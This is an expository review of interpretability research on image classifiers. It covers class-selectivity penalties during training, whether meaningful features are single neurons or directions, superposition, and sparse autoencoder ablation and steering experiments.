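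So early in training, networks behave much like linear classifiers, at least on two-class tasks and with the small training steps used here. But Nakkiran and colleagues stress that the network's own rule for separating the classes may still be very complex, and they didn't measure selectivity. Robinson (2025) comes a little closer to linking linearity with selectivity, finding in *What governs emergence brain like specialized neurons* that specialized neurons can emerge in layers without nonlinear activation functions. But these neurons were specialized in that they matched brain recordings, and they needn't favour any class.

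None of these studies tested whether later layers reuse class signals from earlier ones. One could remove the selective neurons of module 4 during the first epoch and see whether selectivity in module 7 drops more than after removing equally active but unselective neurons.

### When does the penalty hurt?

Ranadive and colleagues then tried to prevent the peak by applying Leavitt and Morcos's penalty, with $\alpha = -20$, to modules 4, 5 and 6. They left out module 7 because its selectivity is plainly useful. Starting the penalty at epoch 0, before any training, reduced accuracy on both the training images and new ones. When the penalty started at epoch 5, the network did almost as well as one without a penalty, and starting at epoch 1, 2, 3 or 4 also did little harm.

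Penalizing selectivity from epoch 1, after it has risen but before it would normally fall, harmed the network very little. If the peak in selectivity helps, it does so within the first epoch.

Two further runs complicate the conclusion. In one, the penalty stayed on for the first 60 epochs, and the network never caught up. In the other, the penalty stopped after the first four epochs, and the network slowly recovered.

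| Penalty in the first epochs | Penalty afterwards | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | baseline |
| No | Yes | almost at baseline |
| Yes | No | low at first, recovered by about epoch 20 |
| Yes | Yes | still below baseline after 60 epochs |

Suppressing selectivity early in training did lasting harm only if the suppression continued. A network that misses the early peak in selectivity can still become accurate if it can develop selectivity later, so the peak isn't strictly necessary. This makes the result weaker than the "critical periods" the paper compares it to, in which temporary defects in the training images impair a network even after the defects are gone (Achille 2017, *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*).

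The timing mattered only under strong penalties. It made little difference at $\alpha = -1$, but at −5 the earlier start was already worse.

### Would any strong penalty do the same?

A network that assigns equal probability to 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. With $\alpha = -20$, lowering the mean selectivity index by 0.1 reduces the loss by 2, compared with only 0.1 when $\alpha = -1$. In the first batches at −20, training can therefore reduce the loss a great deal by evening out the neurons' responses, without learning anything about the images. The damage at −20 might come from training reducing the penalty instead of learning to classify, regardless of which property the penalty targets. A network that has already trained for an epoch has working weights to start from and may be harder to disrupt.

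Rewarding selectivity gave results that fit this reading. Ranadive and colleagues rewarded it in modules 4 to 6 for the first four epochs, with $\alpha$ at 10 and 20. The selectivity index rose close to 1 and accuracy was much worse. Weaker rewards of 1 and 5, applied to all the modules, also did harm, even when applied for only one epoch. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that networks learn roughly the right amount of selectivity by themselves. But any strong pressure unrelated to getting the answers right could equally explain why early training went badly.

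The direction of the pressure seems to matter, not only its strength, because a reward of 1 hurt performance and a penalty of 1 did not. But the reward of 1 also applied to module 7, which the penalty excluded, and this might account for the difference.

Networks penalized for selectivity and networks rewarded for it also both predicted a few classes too often in the first few epochs. Ranadive and colleagues suspect that manipulating selectivity disrupts learning in this way. But a network may favour a few classes whenever it has learned little, whatever the cause.

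Research on more common regularizers gives some reason to expect such timing effects. *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (2019) studies weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and data augmentation, which alters the training images. Ranadive and colleagues summarize it as finding that adding these regularizers after the early phase of training had little effect on performance, as did removing them then. A selectivity penalty that does little when it starts late may be behaving like other regularizers. Early fragility is general enough that *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports it in networks with no nonlinearity.

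If Ranadive and colleagues computed the index batch by batch, as Leavitt and Morcos did, their batches were small enough that it would mostly have measured selectivity for single images. Shuffling the labels within a batch would then hardly have changed the penalty. The penalty did reduce class selectivity, but it presumably also reduced much of the information that the neurons' average responses carried about the images in general.

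A control could penalize selectivity for arbitrary groups of images, with its strength adjusted to change the weights as much in the first epoch as the class penalty does. Both penalties would need batches with perhaps 20 images per class, so that a class differs from an arbitrary group. If only the class penalty did harm when applied from epoch 0, the early peak in selectivity would look useful. If both penalties did harm when applied from epoch 0 but neither did when applied from epoch 1, the timing would be evidence about early training in general rather than selectivity in particular.

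### Networks that did well under a constant penalty

Leavitt and Morcos applied their penalty throughout training, and some of their networks became more accurate, including ResNet18. A ResNet50 trained on Tiny ImageNet gained over 1 percentage point. This mostly agrees with the later results, since the gains came from mild penalties and $\alpha = -1$ didn't harm the ImageNet networks either. Stronger penalties lowered ResNet18's accuracy too, and applying the penalty early in training began to harm the ImageNet networks at some $\alpha$ between −1 and −5.

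The ResNet20 results are harder to explain. On CIFAR-10, the network lost little accuracy until the penalty reached −30, even though the penalty applied to every hidden layer from the start of training. Perhaps early selectivity helps only when there are many classes to learn, and ten are too few. But a CIFAR-10 batch of 256 images contains about 26 per class, so the penalty did target class selectivity there, whereas the ImageNet penalty may have reduced accuracy in some other way. These two explanations are hard to separate.

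Leavitt and Morcos also ran a version in which the penalty or reward for selectivity grew gradually over the first five epochs. This should have spared part of the early peak, yet penalized networks did about as well as under a constant penalty. The gradual start slightly reduced the damage from rewarding selectivity, and they attribute part of that damage to the reward forcing networks into poor solutions early in training.

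## Is the single neuron the right thing to test?

Most of the experiments so far intervened on neurons, one at a time or in groups. They could miss a network's meaningful parts if those parts are directions, meaning weighted combinations of a layer's neurons. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2013 about whether the meaningful parts are neurons or directions. The evidence indicates that neurons match recognizable concepts much better than random directions do, but that well-chosen directions usually match those concepts better still.

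### A class along the diagonal

Suppose two neurons respond to three classes as follows:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Trees | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Labradors | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Neuron 1 responds most to buses and neuron 2 to trees, so an experimenter who examined them separately would find no Labrador neuron. But on a graph with one neuron's response on each axis, the Labradors lie furthest along the diagonal. If a neuron in the next layer adds the two responses, subtracts 6 and applies ReLU, its output is 2 for Labradors and 0 for buses and trees.

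Ablating neuron 1 lowers the Labradors' sum to 4, which stops the next neuron from firing. The experimenter would find that removing a bus neuron stops the network from recognizing Labradors, and might conclude that selectivity is a poor guide to importance. That conclusion would be correct for neuron 1, but the network does depend on a Labrador-selective direction.

### Are random directions just as meaningful?

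Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that individual neurons have no special status and that the meaning lies in the whole space of responses. They found the held-out pictures that most strongly activated a given neuron, then did the same for random directions in the same layer. In a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, the top pictures for a neuron shared a feature such as a rounded lower stroke, and so did the top pictures for a random direction. AlexNet gave similar results on ImageNet.

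They judged the pictures by eye and looked only at the strongest responses. A neuron's top pictures can look consistent even if the neuron misses most of a class, as with the monarch neuron in AlexNet.

Bau and colleagues tested the claim with Network Dissection, which measures how well a neuron's active regions overlap with labelled concepts. They took the 256 neurons in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on scenes and applied a random rotation, so that each new axis mixed all 256 neurons. If most directions were meaningful, the new axes should have matched about as many concepts as the neurons did, but they matched 80% fewer. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew as the rotation increased.

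The rotation loses no information, and later layers can learn to use the rotated responses. In the journal version of Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet's fully connected layers from scratch, with the convolutional layers fixed, and reached 51.9% accuracy on unrotated responses and 51.7% on rotated ones. So a network can be accurate without neurons that match concepts.

They also found an explanation for the earlier result. The top pictures for some combinations of neurons looked highly consistent, for instance showing heads, but across the whole dataset these combinations overlapped with heads less than the best single neuron did. Top pictures can therefore make a random direction look more meaningful than it is.

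The rotation experiment shows that neurons are better than random directions, but not that they are the best directions. In a layer of 256 neurons, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, with a typical cosine of 1/16. So even if the meaningful directions were all some way off the neuron axes, the neurons could still be much closer to them than random directions are. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a neuron hurts the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction does, but this result has the same limitation.

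Batch normalization may also affect how well individual neurons match concepts. Adding it to AlexNet greatly reduced the number of concepts matched by single neurons but left accuracy about the same. Zhou and colleagues suggest that batch normalization makes it easier for a layer's axes to rotate during training. This is a guess, since batch normalization itself only rescales each neuron separately. If the guess is right, single-neuron ablation would be a worse test in networks with batch normalization, including the convolutional networks of Morcos and colleagues.

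### Why ReLU can favour the neurons

In a purely linear network, there would be little reason to expect concepts to align with neurons. Rotating a layer's responses and adjusting the next layer's weights to match would leave every class score the same.

ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two neurons have values of 2 and −2. ReLU turns these into 2 and 0. If we first rotate the axes 45 degrees clockwise, the values become 2.83 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 2 and −2 again.

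A concept benefits from having a neuron to itself because bias and ReLU act on each neuron separately. Suppose a Labrador signal is 5 on Labradors and 1 on many other furry things. If one neuron carries only this signal, a bias of −1 followed by ReLU removes the response to the other furry things. If the signal is spread evenly across two neurons that also carry other signals, changing either neuron's bias would disturb those signals too.

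So we should expect some, but not perfect, alignment with neurons, because the next layer can compute a weighted sum along any direction. The argument is also weaker for the main pathway of a vision transformer, which adds the outputs of successive layers without applying a function like ReLU to each number.

### How many neurons does a concept take?

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for the best combination of neurons instead of a random one. Using the labelled pictures from Network Dissection, they trained weights for each concept to combine all the neurons in a layer of AlexNet. They did this for two tasks, marking the pixels that show the concept and deciding whether a picture contains it. They compared each combination with the best single neuron on pictures not used to choose either.

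In conv5, the combination did at least as well as the best neuron for 75.7% of concepts on the pixel task and 88.1% on the other task. In conv1, the figures were 91.6% and 87.8%. In networks trained on labels, the combination's average overlap score on the pixel task was two to four times that of the best neuron.

A single neuron is a combination with only one non-zero weight, so with unlimited data the best combination could never do worse than a single neuron. Most of the exceptions came from a shortage of data. When the task was to decide whether a picture contains a concept, the combination did worse than a single neuron for 133 concepts in conv5, and 103 of these had at most 20 training pictures showing the concept. The number of neurons a good combination needs is more informative. For deciding whether a concept was present, performance mostly stopped improving at about 50 of conv5's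 256 neurons, and scenes needed only about 15. For marking pixels, 8 neurons were enough for materials and parts and 16 for objects, but colours needed 128.

Individual neurons still matter in these combinations. For about 82% of the concepts in conv5, neurons that matched the concept better by themselves also tended to get larger weights. A concept therefore seems to be represented mainly by a few neurons, with smaller contributions from a number of others.

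A single neuron can also respond to several concepts. One conv5 neuron responds to the torsos of sheep, cows and horses. About 15% of conv1's neurons were the best match for at least 20 concepts on the first task and at least 30 on the second. Some sharing was inevitable, because the experiment had about 11 concepts per conv1 neuron on the first task and 19 on the second.

Like any probe, these combinations show where a concept is available, and not whether AlexNet's own later layers combine the neurons in that way.

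### Tracing a dog's head through the weights

Olah and colleagues try to answer that objection in *Zoom In* by reading the network's weights. They define a feature as a direction, but they find that in InceptionV1 the direction is often a single neuron, or close enough to one to study.

Their best example for a high-level concept is the neuron that responds to dogs' heads from any angle. Several layers lead up to it:

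1. Separate neurons detect parts of dogs facing left and parts of dogs facing right. The two sets form mirrored pathways over three layers.
2. At each step, the pathways inhibit each other through negative weights. If the evidence is 5 for a left-facing head and 2 for a right-facing one, and each pathway subtracts the other's evidence, ReLU leaves 3 and 0.
3. Neurons that detect a head joined to a neck have positive weights for the head only on the side where it should be.
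4. The final neuron has positive weights from both pathways, so it responds to a head facing either way.

The weights show that the network learned to detect something more specific than eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

Weights are also better evidence than responses about what later layers receive from a neuron, but they don't show how many dogs the network would misclassify without it. InceptionV1 has more direct routes from parts of heads to the later head detectors, so the mirrored pathways could be partly redundant. Olah and colleagues planned to test their account by editing the weights, and that kind of experiment could show how much the network depends on these pathways.

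### Neurons with several unrelated jobs

Some neurons in the same network fit the single-neuron view badly. One responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Synthesized pictures that excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, which have no visual feature in common. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic.

The weights also show how this can happen. One neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over many neurons, most of which mainly detect dogs, instead of passing it to another car neuron. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it lets a network store more features than it has neurons.

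A small example shows how four concepts can fit into three neurons:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle's head | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Terrier's head | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Collie's head | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Car | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A car neuron in the next layer can add the three responses, subtract 4 and apply ReLU. Its output is 2 for a car and 0 for any one dog. A poodle neuron can subtract neuron 2 from neuron 1, which gives 3 for poodles and at most 0 for cars and other dogs. The scheme fails if a poodle and a terrier appear together, because their responses add up to 6, the same total as for a car. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely appear in the same picture, and Olah and colleagues suggest that dogs and cars are such a case.

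Neuron 1 has a selectivity index of 0.64 and looks like a poodle neuron. Removing it has a different effect from removing the car direction, which means subtracting the average of the three responses from each of them:

| Removed | Poodle neuron's response to poodles | Car neuron's response to cars |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car direction | 3 | 0 |

Ablating a polysemantic neuron tests all of its functions at once. If a neuron looks selective for poodles but also responds to cars, any loss of accuracy on cars counts towards its measured importance. The ablation also understates how much the network depends on car-selective parts in general if other neurons carry enough of the car signal to make up for the loss.

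Superposition might help explain why selective neurons often seemed less important than others. A neuron that helps represent more features tends to have a lower selectivity index, and removing it disrupts more classes. The network could therefore depend heavily on selective directions even if removing its least selective neurons did the most damage. It is unclear how much of the correlation between low selectivity and importance is due to superposition.

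### Are single neurons a red herring?

Leavitt and Morcos argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that researchers study single neurons largely because they are easy to visualize. Seeing the images that excite a neuron encourages people to assume that the images are typical of what the neuron responds to, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that it is representative of the network.

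The first assumption can fail even for a neuron with a simple preference. Leavitt and Morcos take an example from Huszár (2017), in which a neuron responds to pictures of random noise. An algorithm that searches for the neuron's ideal picture may return a plain grey square. The grey square is the average of all the noise pictures and so the most probable single picture, but a typical noise picture looks like static.

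They argue against the other two assumptions by citing the ablation studies and their own finding that networks can largely do without class selectivity. They suggest that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" and recommend studying patterns across many neurons.

The best defense of studying single neurons is that this evidence concerns class selectivity, and a curve detector may have very little of it. We also can't learn how an ordinary network works from one trained with a selectivity penalty. And Olah and colleagues' claims are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when its weights change. For curve detectors they went further and set all the weights by hand according to their account, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

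Leavitt and Morcos have a good answer to this, which is that reconstructing a curve detector shows how the neuron works but not how much the classifier relies on it. Olah and colleagues accept that claims about small circuits are much narrower than claims about a network's behaviour, and that polysemantic neurons are a major obstacle. Superposition is not a full defence of class selectivity either, because in their off-axis controls Leavitt and Morcos found less selectivity in combinations of neurons as well.

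Both sides accept that a network's features can be directions, and they differ mainly on how often a single neuron is a good substitute for a direction. Leavitt and Morcos propose a test that could settle this by comparing the effect of removing selective directions with that of removing single neurons.

Every neuron is also a direction, so the most damaging direction must do at least as much damage as the most damaging neuron. For a fair test, an experimenter would have to choose both the neuron and the direction by their responses before measuring the damage.

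### Learning directions that are seldom active

A sparse autoencoder is a way to find candidate directions without labels. It is a small network trained on the responses of one layer of a larger network. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, uses a standard design. An encoder turns the layer's responses $x$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

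$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Each number in $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the decoder gives each feature a direction in the original layer. Training minimizes

$$\text{loss} = \text{mean squared error}(\hat{x}, x) + \lambda\,\text{mean}(|z|)$$

The first term requires an accurate reconstruction. The second makes activity costly, so most features are at zero for most pictures.

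The car example shows why this can undo superposition. If the autoencoder has only the three neuron directions, rebuilding a car's responses of 2, 2 and 2 takes a total activity of 6. With a fourth direction of length 1 along the diagonal, it takes only $2\sqrt{3}$, about 3.5. If the data contain enough cars, the penalty favours a separate car feature.

Features usually far outnumber neurons. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) uses 49,152 features for layers that are 768 numbers wide in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with written descriptions. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a tabby cat".

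### What happens when researchers change these directions?

Sharma tested autoencoder features from a ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network, which classified photographs into 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The autoencoder had 8,192 features for the 768 neurons in the network's last stage. Sharma chose eight that were easy to interpret, including ones for landing gear, cockpits and biplane struts. Three of the eight were class-selective, at least at their strongest, because the 50 patches that most activated each one all showed a single family, such as the Boeing 747.

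Sharma then set one feature to zero, rebuilt the layer's responses, and ran the rest of the network on the pictures where that feature was most active. Removing a feature at all 49 positions in the picture lowered the correct class's score by only 0.098 on average, and no prediction changed. If the other scores stayed the same, that drop would reduce a confidence of 95% to about 94.5%.

So a feature can be recognizable, seldom active and selective, yet make almost no difference when removed alone. Many single neurons show the same pattern. Redundancy is one possible reason. Another is that the network averages its responses over all 49 positions before computing the class scores, which dilutes a feature active at only a few of them. Eight hand-picked features are a small sample, and the controls were random features rather than neurons, so we can't tell from this experiment whether sparse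 features matter more than neurons do.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features by amplifying them. They fixed one feature at a very high value throughout the picture and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 concepts. Of 12,000 features in a late layer, 1,322 had a strong effect by their measure, and about 100 could push nearly all the probability onto one concept, such as "dragon". A similar proportion of neurons had a strong effect, and the strongest neurons had as much effect as the strongest features. But the neurons could steer CLIP toward only about 50 of the concepts, compared with about 550 for the features.

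Much of this advantage could come simply from testing more features than neurons. Joseph and colleagues sampled a quarter of each. If the neurons were the layer's 768 outputs, they tested 192 neurons and some 12,000 features. In that case, the features reached 11 times as many concepts, but there were about 60 times as many of them, so the typical neuron did better than the typical feature. The result does show that sparse features offer a larger set of useful controls, which is what someone editing a model would want.

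Amplifying a dragon feature to an extreme value also shows only what the later layers would do with it, while ablation tests how much they use it on ordinary pictures. The experiments that suppress features are therefore more relevant. CLIP can mistake an object for a tiger if someone writes "tiger" on the photograph, and suppressing features that respond to written text made it less prone to this mistake. Suppressing features for blond hair improved its classification of gender, and suppressing features for land and water backgrounds improved its classification of birds.

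These results are good evidence that CLIP's answers depend on concept-selective directions, at least when the concept is misleading. They are weaker evidence about class-selective directions, because text, hair and backgrounds are not the classes CLIP had to recognize.

Another difficulty is that the features depend on the autoencoder as well as the network. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) compares autoencoder designs by how accurately a model classifies ImageNet with different numbers of features switched on. With all 49,152 features on, a standard design reached 63.67% and the paper's new design reached 65.09%. With only 50 on, they reached 34.87% and 59.95%. Someone using the standard design would conclude that the information is spread over many more directions than someone using the new one would.

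Even two autoencoders of the same design can divide a layer differently if they start from different random weights. One might have a single Labrador feature where the other has separate features for yellow and black Labradors, and removing one of those would do less damage. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests this directly by removing a feature, removing its closest match from a second autoencoder, and measuring how similar the effects are. It also tries replacements built from several features, in case the second autoencoder has split that feature.

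Work with sparse autoencoders therefore gives new support to the claim that selective parts matter, but mainly for concepts and groups of features, and not yet for single class-selective parts. A stronger test would be to select, within one classifier, the neurons and the sparse features that respond most selectively to each class, then remove each set with a change of the same overall size and compare how much accuracy on that class drops for new pictures. *Mammo-SAE* (2025), which studies a mammogram model, includes a second test that would be useful here. Besides zeroing the features most associated with a class, it keeps only those features and zeroes the rest, much as Bau and colleagues did with the neurons for ski resorts.
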